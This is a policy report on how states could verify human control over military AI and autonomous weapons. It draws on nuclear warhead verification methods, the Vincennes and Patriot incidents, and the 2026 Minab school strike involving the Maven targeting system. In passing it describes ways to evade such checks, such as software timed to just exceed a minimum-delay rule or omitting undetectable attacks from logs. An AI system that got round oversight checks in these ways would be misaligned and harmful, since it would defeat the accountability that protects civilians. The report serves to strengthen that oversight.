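In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on how the agency could inspect plutonium from weapons. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna, the resulting method used an information barrier while checking for the presence of plutonium and measuring its isotopic composition and mass.

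Russian engineers later built such a machine at Sarov, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes its three lights. One turned green if a container held plutonium, another if it held more than 2 kg of plutonium, and the third if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The lights were correct for every test source. When somebody opened the door to the electronics during a secret measurement, the machine shut itself down. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports the same safeguard in an American machine shown to Russian visitors.

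The Americans at Sarov had to stay in a conference room and watch the measurements on video each afternoon, so they needed to know that the video was genuine. Every morning they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. A fresh random number in a signed order similarly shows that the order wasn't prepared in advance.

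Norway and the United Kingdom built two prototypes of a lighter, battery-powered barrier with a green light and a red light. It worked all four times the inspectors used it in the 2009 exercise, though they used it on radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it on standard samples in 2014. In 2015 the two governments still called it a research tool.

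They had run into two problems. First, convincing both sides that the equipment was genuine and had not been altered was slow and complicated, a problem the Trilateral Initiative had also left unresolved. The second was the "initialization problem", which meant that inspectors could follow a container throughout dismantling but could not confirm by measurement that the object inside had ever been the declared bomb.

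An information barrier could perform some checks on engagement records more easily than others. It could calculate a file's hash and display it so that inspectors could compare it with the one they collected after the attack. It could also check that the signatures came from registered keys, that the order came before the launch, and that the target was on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Judging from video whether the operator had good reason to attack is much harder to automate, and few rivals would accept an image-recognition program's finding that the attack was justified.

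Fixed tests also make cheating easier. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the parties agree on thresholds, the warheads' owner knows exactly which diversions will escape detection. Similarly, a state that knows the minimum delay is 20 seconds can have a program wait for 21.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

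A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Glaser and colleagues, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same large number of marbles, which she has chosen at random.
2. Bob picks nine of the pairs and counts the marbles to make sure that the buckets match.
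3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If he finds 5,312 marbles in each, the bags held equal numbers.

Bob can't work out what was in the bags because he never saw how many marbles the last two buckets held beforehand. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets to hide a difference between the bags, she would have succeeded only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

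Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied this to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a set of detectors. The resulting pattern would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the pattern from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the inspected warhead is the same, the pattern and its negative add up to the same count in every detector, as though no warhead had been there. No machine records the secret pattern during the inspection, so no information barrier is needed to hide it.

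An owner might try to cheat by loading detectors with a negative that matches a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. With one genuine warhead and one fake, the owner has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because a mismatch between the negative and the object leaves a visible pattern.

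Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on small cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood. The matching object gave a flat result, with only the expected noise. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. One had the arrangement reversed, one had an extra steel cube and one was missing a steel cube. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and noise alone would produce a difference that large about once in 77 tests. The researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for differences of that size. They used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

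The method also needs a genuine warhead for comparison. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes finding one as an open question, because confirming that a warhead is genuine would require classified knowledge of where it has been.

Comparison with a reference item suits warheads because a state makes many to the same design, but every attack is different, so there is no reference attack. A digital zero-knowledge proof is more promising because it can show that a sealed record follows a rule. In Perry and Zhukov's system, each new entry for a warhead comes with a proof that the change since the previous entry was legal, such as that a train journey took no longer than the treaty permits. The other side doesn't learn which warhead moved, where it went, or even how many warheads exist. If a blizzard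 delays the train beyond the permitted time, the owner can't produce the normal proof and has to flag an exception and explain it.

For an attack, the proof might show that the sealed record contains an order with two valid signatures from registered keys, that the order came before the launch, and that the picture was on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The treaty body would learn that this was true without learning who signed, where or when. It could also demand a proof for every attack instead of only a sample.

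The computing would be affordable. Perry and Zhukov's prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof on a rented server and about a fortieth of a second to check one. If a proof about an attack took as long to prepare, it would take 58 such servers to keep up with Ukraine's recorded drone hits. A hash function designed for these proofs would reduce the work considerably. But the estimate covers only proofs about short fields, such as times and signatures. Proving anything about the contents of a video would take far more computing, so the treaty body might be able to confirm that a picture was on the screen but not what it showed.

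The checker has to trust the one-time setup that produces the proof system's public parameters, because anyone who kept its secret numbers could forge proofs. Both states can take part in the setup to prevent this. Ensuring that the data are accurate is harder. Perry and Zhukov argue that Russia and the United States keep accurate warhead inventories out of self-interest, since a government that loses track of a warhead risks theft or unauthorized use. An army has a similar reason to count its missiles, but much less need for an accurate record of whether a person or a program approved each launch.

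### Trusted hardware

A protected processor that can attest to the software it is running could serve as an information barrier. The state would send it the encrypted record, and the processor would run a checking program that both sides had read, then sign the result. It could process video at ordinary speed, which zero-knowledge proofs can't yet do. The treaty body would learn the result and which program had produced it, but as with any attestation, it would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

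Deciding where to keep such a machine is difficult because the state could alter it if it were in the state's building, and the treaty body might find a way to extract the secrets if it held the machine instead. Glaser and colleagues call the two requirements certification, in which the owner makes sure that the machine leaks nothing, and authentication, in which the inspectors make sure that it works as designed. Whichever side handles the machine last could undo the other side's check.

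Norway and the United Kingdom partly addressed this problem by building their barrier from cheap standard modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and take the original away to examine. Afterward, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data. Suppose a state supplies ten circuit boards and has rigged one. If the inspectors choose one at random for use and dismantle the other nine, the rigged board has a one in ten chance of ending up in the machine. Rigging more boards would make discovery more likely. This works only for changes that inspectors can recognize, and an alteration inside a chip may be too small to find.

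### Does secrecy make verification impossible?

Mittelsteadt lists secrecy among the main reasons experts dismiss inspections of military AI as too difficult. The nuclear experiments are good evidence that secrecy need not prevent inspections. Warhead designs are among a state's most important secrets, yet a Russian weapons laboratory under contract with an American laboratory built a machine that could check plutonium without revealing those designs, and showed the Americans that it worked.

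Nobody has used these methods to verify a treaty, though, partly for political reasons. By 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the Trilateral Initiative. They called it a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the atomic energy agency, but those negotiations never took place. The New START treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Even when a method protects their secrets, governments may have other reasons to refuse inspections.

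Cryptography can hide the contents of an engagement log, but it doesn't fix the two main weaknesses of any such log. It can't show that the sensors recorded what really happened, or that the state included every weapon and attack.

A rival can help to test the list because it has its own evidence of the attacks against it, from craters, wreckage and casualties. Suppose it has evidence of 300 attacks, and the treaty body asks the state to open the sealed entries for those places and times. If all 300 are there, then by the sampling arithmetic the state has probably left off fewer than 1 per cent of its attacks. This holds only if the state couldn't predict which attacks the rival would detect. Otherwise it might leave out those likely to go undetected, such as a strike on a remote road with no survivors. The requests also reveal what the rival knows, so the treaty body should mix them with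 requests about places and times chosen at random.

No comparable test exists for the approval. A rival can see the crater, but the evidence that a person approved the attack comes from a console in a room the attacking state controls. To trust that evidence, inspectors would need physical access to the console, its camera and the wires between them, even if they never saw any of the video.

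## Reviews after an incident

An armed force's own investigators can examine the console, question the crew and read the classified files, so they avoid most of the obstacles that stop a foreign inspector. Armed forces already hold such inquiries when an attack goes badly wrong, and a few have published enough to show how much investigators can establish from a good record.

### What a review has to reconstruct

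It is usually easy to find out whether somebody approved an attack. To find out whether that person made a decision, investigators have to reconstruct five things:

- Data shown: what was on the screen in front of the person, which may be less than the computers held.
- Recommendation: what the machine or the staff advised, and on what evidence.
- Approval: who gave it, by what act, and whether the weapon would have fired anyway.
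- Time: how long the person had with the evidence, and how many other decisions they were making.
- Alternatives: what else the person could have done, such as waiting or asking for a newer photograph.

An engagement log can cover most of the first four but contains little about alternatives, because it does not record information that nobody requested, such as a photograph. Investigators have to use other sources to find out what was available at the time. They also have to ask whether the person could realistically have refused, which may depend on how their superiors had treated earlier refusals.

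### The Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several told investigators that it had been descending and gaining speed as it approached the ship.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and controls the missiles, had recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the tapes with the crew's statements. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. It was inside the commercial air corridor, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. A sailor had reported a military code, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from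 military aircraft on the ground at the airport.

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself, about seven minutes after the airliner took off, so there was no doubt that a human had approved the launch. The bad advice came from his crew, who believed the wrong altitude when the computer had the right one, which is the reverse of automation bias.

The tapes did not show why the crew misjudged whether the aircraft was climbing, but the display was part of the reason. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller ones and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's report also suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, but that was an inference from interviews. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged that it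 was not a threat.

The Pentagon published a version of the report within seven weeks, although it contradicted the navy's crew. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably in the circumstances. The published version omitted that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters, although the navy had known the ship's position all along. Newsweek and ABC News reported this in 1992, and Crowe then acknowledged it.

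### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad. The Tornado had also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure.

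The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. So a person approved the attack, but had little information beyond the system's classification and an unanswered query.

The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. A log of this attack would contain a deliberate human order just before the launch. An investigator would have to know what the order meant and which mode the battery was in to see that nobody had approved the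 shot. The equipment could fire in either mode, so neither attack had a human decision point in the full sense, even though a person approved the first.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and called for operators to be more involved, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot fire units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

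These inquiries had an advantage that most lack, because the dead were on the same side as the people who held the records, and both governments had to keep flying aircraft past the same batteries.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months identifying the victims. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the group has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 school staff. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. Some press reports put the death toll at 175 or more.

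The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) found from satellite images that an inner wall went up between February and September 2016, and that the school got a separate entrance without a security post. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) adds that a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings, and that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

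American databases still listed the building as military. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* how such a site normally reaches a strike plan. Analysts choose it in advance and put it on a list that US Central Command (Centcom) maintains and military lawyers scrutinize. In the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, human reviewers look at the target again. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab.

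In July, 25 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the strike (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their letter cites press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but no one updated the database.

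The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans of attack. According to Torpey, the Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

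The Decoder relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized documents. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the file on the school.

### Did a human verify the target?

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven played in identifying the school and whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

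Anonymous officials have given several explanations. In March they told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and "unlikely" to be AI, as Gizmodo reported. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven. According to Torpey's summary of that investigation, some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it was unclear why.

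Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have left an outdated entry in the database, the software could have carried it forward, and other people could have assumed the software would have caught any mistake. "Humans were to blame" is therefore a poor answer to the lawmakers' question, because it would be true whether reviewers examined the school and misjudged it or nobody looked at it.

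The senators' letter mentions an allegation that the system contained warnings that the intelligence was old, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If those warnings appeared in Maven, the allegation is hard to reconcile with its users' complaint that it failed to flag stale records. The warnings may have been in another system, or different people may have seen them. A copy of what was on the reviewers' screens would probably resolve this quickly.

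Somebody almost certainly approved the strike, because the missiles were reportedly Tomahawks, which fly to targets that people program before launch. It is unclear whether whoever approved it had enough information and time to judge the target. No published evidence shows that they saw anything that could have led them to refuse, and Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

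The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which nobody has published. If ten reviewers had worked around the clock for 48 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would have had about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time; with a hundred reviewers, it would have had almost five hours. Bloomberg's sources say the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmations. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

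| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed at least 157 people, including 123 children | Names collected by Airwars | Established |
| A wall had separated the school from the base since 2016 | Satellite images | Established |
| American missiles hit the school | Video, and a preliminary military finding described by officials | Very likely, though President Trump disputes it |
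| The target data were out of date | Officials speaking to several news organizations | Reported, and consistent with the images |
| An analyst noticed the school in 2019 | Officials and press reports | Reported |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials speaking to Bloomberg | Reported, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Who approved the strike, what they saw and for how long | None published | Unknown |

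### The unreleased report

On 10 March the White House said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Pentagon officials said they had handed the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom. Egypt Independent reports that the general submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and that Centcom then held on to it. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was nearly finished. He called it "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters.

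Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us." By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the Minab school report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December, there was still no sign of a published report.

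The Associated Press contrasts this with an August 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, for which the Pentagon took responsibility within a month. The Pentagon first defended the strike and changed its account only after The New York Times published an investigation.

### Who investigates

The armed force has by far the best access. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that its investigators in the Minab case were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. No outsider could do that without the Pentagon's consent. But the Pentagon also decides what to publish and when, and it may be protecting its leaders as well as its secrets.

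A legislature can press for the release of an investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Defence Secretary Hegseth's travel budget. WOKV reports that the money would stay blocked until he submitted several overdue reports, including unredacted investigations of civilian harm. In their July letter, the senators asked for the full report within a week and an unclassified version for the public. No report had been published by December.

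Legislators can also ask about procedures, which is more useful than asking who was at fault. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), the senator asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. Even if the Pentagon never named the officer who approved the strike, the answers would show whether a doubt could have reached that officer.

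Journalists and civil groups established most of what the public knows about Minab. They named the dead, used satellite images to date the wall, and persuaded officials to talk. They did this even though most foreign reporters could not enter Iran, the government had shut down the internet, and bereaved families feared punishment for speaking. But images of a bombed school cannot show what an officer in Florida saw before approving the target, and anonymous officials may have reasons to blame a contractor or another agency.

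Courts may eventually obtain more information. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (Valdez, 2026) describes two suits that seek to make the military comply with requests for public information. Press TV, which is Iranian state media, reports in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that Iran has submitted evidence to courts in those countries. However, governments can usually resist handing over military secrets in such cases.

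A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further legally than any of these. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Torpey, it found that American forces had not done all they could to check whether the building was a military target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". The mission could reach this conclusion without the Pentagon's report because public evidence, including a website, showed that the building was a school. This method would work much less well for a drone strike on a truck on an empty road, where there would be less public evidence of what the target was.

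A treaty body could add the power to demand the record itself. The nearest model is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state. No member has ever used it, partly because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and a successful one might reveal how the accuser knew. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing commission set up under the Geneva Conventions' first protocol, needs the consent of the states concerned before it can investigate. It offered to investigate after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but neither the American nor the Afghan government accepted.

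A body with a right of challenge would work better if its reviews started automatically. A treaty could require states to hand over the record of any attack credibly reported to have killed more than, say, ten civilians, so that no government had to make an accusation. If the attacker had already sealed its logs, the body could also detect any later edits. The attacker could still refuse, but it would be breaking a specific treaty obligation with a deadline, whereas the Pentagon has only failed to keep its own promise.

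The December 2025 draft of the UN text called only for "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. It is unclear from published accounts whether that clause survived in the version adopted in September 2026. Those accounts mention accountability and a responsible chain of command, but no duty to publish findings or admit outside investigators. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab would apparently satisfy a requirement for an internal mechanism, since the mechanism exists and has produced a report.

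### What reviews miss

Most attacks are never reviewed. Cooper told senators in May that 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation, according to The Intercept (2026). The official count of civilians killed in Iran is at least 2,362. Centcom's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, who was still working on Yemen, and an official expected hundreds of cases from Iran. Minab received an inquiry because more than a hundred children died in one place and there was video.

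This selection is a worse problem for human control than for civilian harm. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks without human approval and 990 of them hit enemy vehicles. Only the other ten could produce an outcry, so reviews prompted by outcries would miss at least 99 per cent of the violations. Near misses don't prompt reviews either. Torpey mentions a case in which an analyst's chatbot wrongly indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship, but nobody died, and the public learned of it from journalists. Civil aviation authorities routinely investigate near misses, and armed forces could do the same with attacks that an officer stopped at the last moment. Random checks of sealed logs would cover the attacks that caused no outcry and that nobody stopped.

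The owner's control of the evidence is a serious objection to these reviews, though owners have sometimes published findings against themselves. In 1988 the navy published data that discredited its own crew, and the inquiries of 2003 exposed faults in an expensive American weapon. Owners seem most honest about technical failures and least honest when the findings touch on political decisions, such as where a ship was or how fast a campaign had to move. An outside checker should therefore give more weight to a published finding that harms its publisher than to one that clears it.

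The remaining objection would apply even if a treaty body had full records of all four attacks. If it checked only whether a person had approved each one, the Vincennes, Tornado and very probably Minab cases would pass, although at least 449 people died in them. The F/A-18 case, which had the fewest deaths, would fail.

Those approvals had some value. Without one, investigators in 1988 would have had nobody to question about why a climbing airliner was reported as a descending fighter. But a review that reports only a yes or no will clear the attacks that most need explaining. Reviews should report separately on what the person saw, how long they had and what else they could have done, and be able to find that a human approved an attack without a reasonable chance to refuse it.

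## Transparency declarations and exchanges of data

In a transparency declaration, a government states in advance how its weapons work or how its forces will use them, and other states can compare the statement with what they later see. A review, by contrast, begins after an attack has gone wrong, and the government conducting it may never publish the findings. Governments often make declarations, but they word many of them so loosely that no observation could contradict them.

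### From principles to data

| Declaration | Example | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "People remain in control of our weapons" | Almost nothing, because the words fit nearly any arrangement |
| Published policy | A directive that requires senior officials to review each autonomous weapon | A weapon in service that never had the review |
| List of weapons and their modes | "None of our 600 drones of this type can attack without an operator's order" | A captured drone or an inspection |
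| Notification of a change | "From 1 March, this type will be able to attack without an order" | Evidence that the army made the change in January |
| Data that others can compare with events | Measurements from a missile test that the other side also watched | The other side's own recording |

Most public statements about human control are principles or policies. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which consists mainly of principles, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A published policy at least lets outsiders follow changes. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out that the Pentagon replaced "human operator" with "operator" in its definitions in 2023. The change may only be tidier drafting, but outsiders could ask about it only because both versions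 were public.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) uses the game theory term "cheap talk" for commitments that rivals cannot verify. If honest and dishonest governments make the same statement, it doesn't help a listener tell them apart.

A specific statement is more informative when a dishonest government would hesitate to make it. Let *p* be the chance, in a neighbour's eyes, that a government is honest about human control. Suppose an honest government would certainly make a certain statement, and a dishonest one would make it with probability *q*. After hearing the statement, the neighbour should put the chance of honesty at

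*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is honest about keeping people in control of its weapons. Any government, honest or not, will announce that people remain in control, so *q*, the share of dishonest governments that would make the same declaration, is 1 and the neighbour's estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the government instead declares that none of its 600 drones carries a computer able to recognize targets, a single wreck could expose a lie. Perhaps only 30 per cent of dishonest governments would take that risk, which raises the estimate to 77 per cent. If a year of war follows in which the enemy would have had a 60 per cent chance of finding a drone that contradicted a false declaration, and it finds none, the estimate rises to 89 per cent.

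A detailed declaration doesn't help if nobody can test it. For example, a dishonest government risks little by announcing that version 4.2 of its firing software has no hidden mode. Silence is also hard to interpret, since an honest government may refuse to publish details for ordinary reasons of secrecy.

Küsters and Conradie suggest a better subject for a declaration. They would aim rules at systems whose actions nobody can audit afterwards because no trail links what the machine did to a human decision. A government could declare that it will produce such a trail for any attack within 90 days of a request. Others can test this by requesting one, and the government doesn't have to explain how the weapon works. The trail might still be false, for all the reasons that apply to engagement logs, but a government that repeatedly failed to produce one would have publicly broken its commitment.

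### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

American law requires two declarations to Congress about autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This requirement would cover the update President Trump ordered in June 2026. Section 1066 of the fiscal year 2025 act, as passed in December 2024, requires an annual report to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

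An annual report is much more useful than a principle, because the committees can compare it with budget requests, test results and the previous year's report. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon's own definitions determine which weapons it covers. Under the directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", and selecting might mean only accepting a box on a map. Such a weapon could stay out of the report even if its operators never look at any other evidence.

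The committees could close part of this gap by asking for a list of every weapon with a mode that can fire without an order, whatever the Pentagon calls it, and the number of attacks made in that mode. The report might still arrive late. The draft bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel budget until he delivers other overdue reports suggests that a legal deadline is not always enough. Rival states learn nothing from either law unless the Pentagon or Congress publishes the answers.

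### Photographs, weights and sizes

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces the exchange of military data among states in Europe to the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to voluntary exchanges of information, notification and observation of major military activities. In 1986, still during the Cold War, an agreement in Stockholm added measures that states could verify, including through on-site inspections. The Vienna Document of 1990 added annual exchanges of military information.

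Under the Vienna Document and the now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states supplied photographs of each type of major weapon, along with the main gun's calibre and the unladen weight for tanks and heavily armed combat vehicles. Altmann proposes that states exchange similar information about remotely operated weapons, and suggests including size for uncrewed weapons. States would also have to accept inspections of their bases and observers at their manoeuvres, preferably from a treaty body rather than from one another.

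The two drones on the runway would have identical entries in such an exchange, since neither weight nor calibre depends on who or what decides to fire. Investigators could still use the data to learn which types exist. If a wreck matched no declared type, they could ask its owner to explain why.

Each entry would need to describe behaviour to bear directly on human control. The most testable item is probably what a drone does when its radio link fails. Suppose a government declares that one type of drone flies home when this happens, unless an operator has already approved a target. An enemy that jams these drones every day in a war would test the declaration thousands of times. If jammed drones keep turning towards vehicles that came into view after the link failed, the declaration is false. But the enemy would also learn from the declaration exactly how to send the drones home, which gives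 an army good reason to withhold it. An exchange could limit the damage by covering only types that have already been openly seen to behave this way.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, also concentrates on behaviour. Other navies can see whether an uncrewed ship keeps its distance, even though they can't read its code.

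Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous ships and aircraft. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships, agreed on how to communicate naval movements and set up regular consultations. Under the new agreement, states might share information about deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline to ask what a particular machine is doing. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that states follow because breaking them hurts the violator.

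One rule discussed for incidents agreements is a warning that an autonomous ship will fire back at anyone who fires on it. If every state issued this warning and no ship fired first, encounters at sea might well become safer. But a state that issues the warning also announces that its ship has no human decision point once it comes under attack. An incidents agreement can therefore reduce the risk of accidental war without putting a person in control of any weapon.

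Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. They concede that the markings would be useful only if states had strong incentives to be truthful, and that observers might misunderstand them. A drone with two modes would need a light that changed with the mode, and the drone's owner would control the light.

The same problem affects their idea of closing certain areas to autonomous systems, because a neighbour who sees a drone in a closed area can't tell whether anyone is flying it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes an exclusion zone for all armed uncrewed systems, which is easier to check because a neighbour would only need to know that an armed drone was there, not how it chose its targets. Like a ban on a whole class of drones, the zone would also exclude weapons with an adequate human decision point, but only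 from one area.

Earlier agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions, but Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. India and China had several agreements to restrain their border forces when deadly clashes began in 2020. CNAS thinks those agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. It also expects states to abandon any limits they have placed on lethal autonomy once a large war begins, so a fleet's good behaviour in peacetime would be weak evidence of what it will do in battle.

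Little work has gone into these proposals. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

### Shared reviews and shared vocabulary

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. These reviews contain much of what a verifier would want to know, but governments rarely disclose them. Horowitz and Scharre note that the American military encourages other countries to conduct rigorous reviews but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons.

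Australia has tried to get governments to share at least their methods for the legal review of autonomous weapons. A meeting in Sydney in March 2023 produced a list of 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries conduct these reviews, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarizes their presentations.

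Exchanging methods may improve the reviews, but it reveals nothing about particular weapons. A successful review is not evidence of human control either, since a government may conclude that a weapon that attacks by itself is lawful. A government could help a checker more by publishing whether each weapon it reviews can fire in any mode without an operator's order. A yes or no would reveal little about tactics or sensors, and examining a captured weapon might prove the answer wrong.

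Brazil has proposed a common vocabulary. Its working paper for the 2025 talks presents IEEE 7007, a technical standard from an international association of engineers, as a possible "building block" for confidence-building measures. The paper is listed among Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a paper with nearly the same title from March 2024.

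Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) explain in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* that the standard is an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations that a computer can process. In it, a robot is a kind of agent, an agent applies a plan, and the plan consists of actions and must satisfy norms. Prestes et al. warn that loose definitions leave gaps. For example, if a law defines AI as software that learns from its user's data, the definition excludes a weapon that follows fixed rules.

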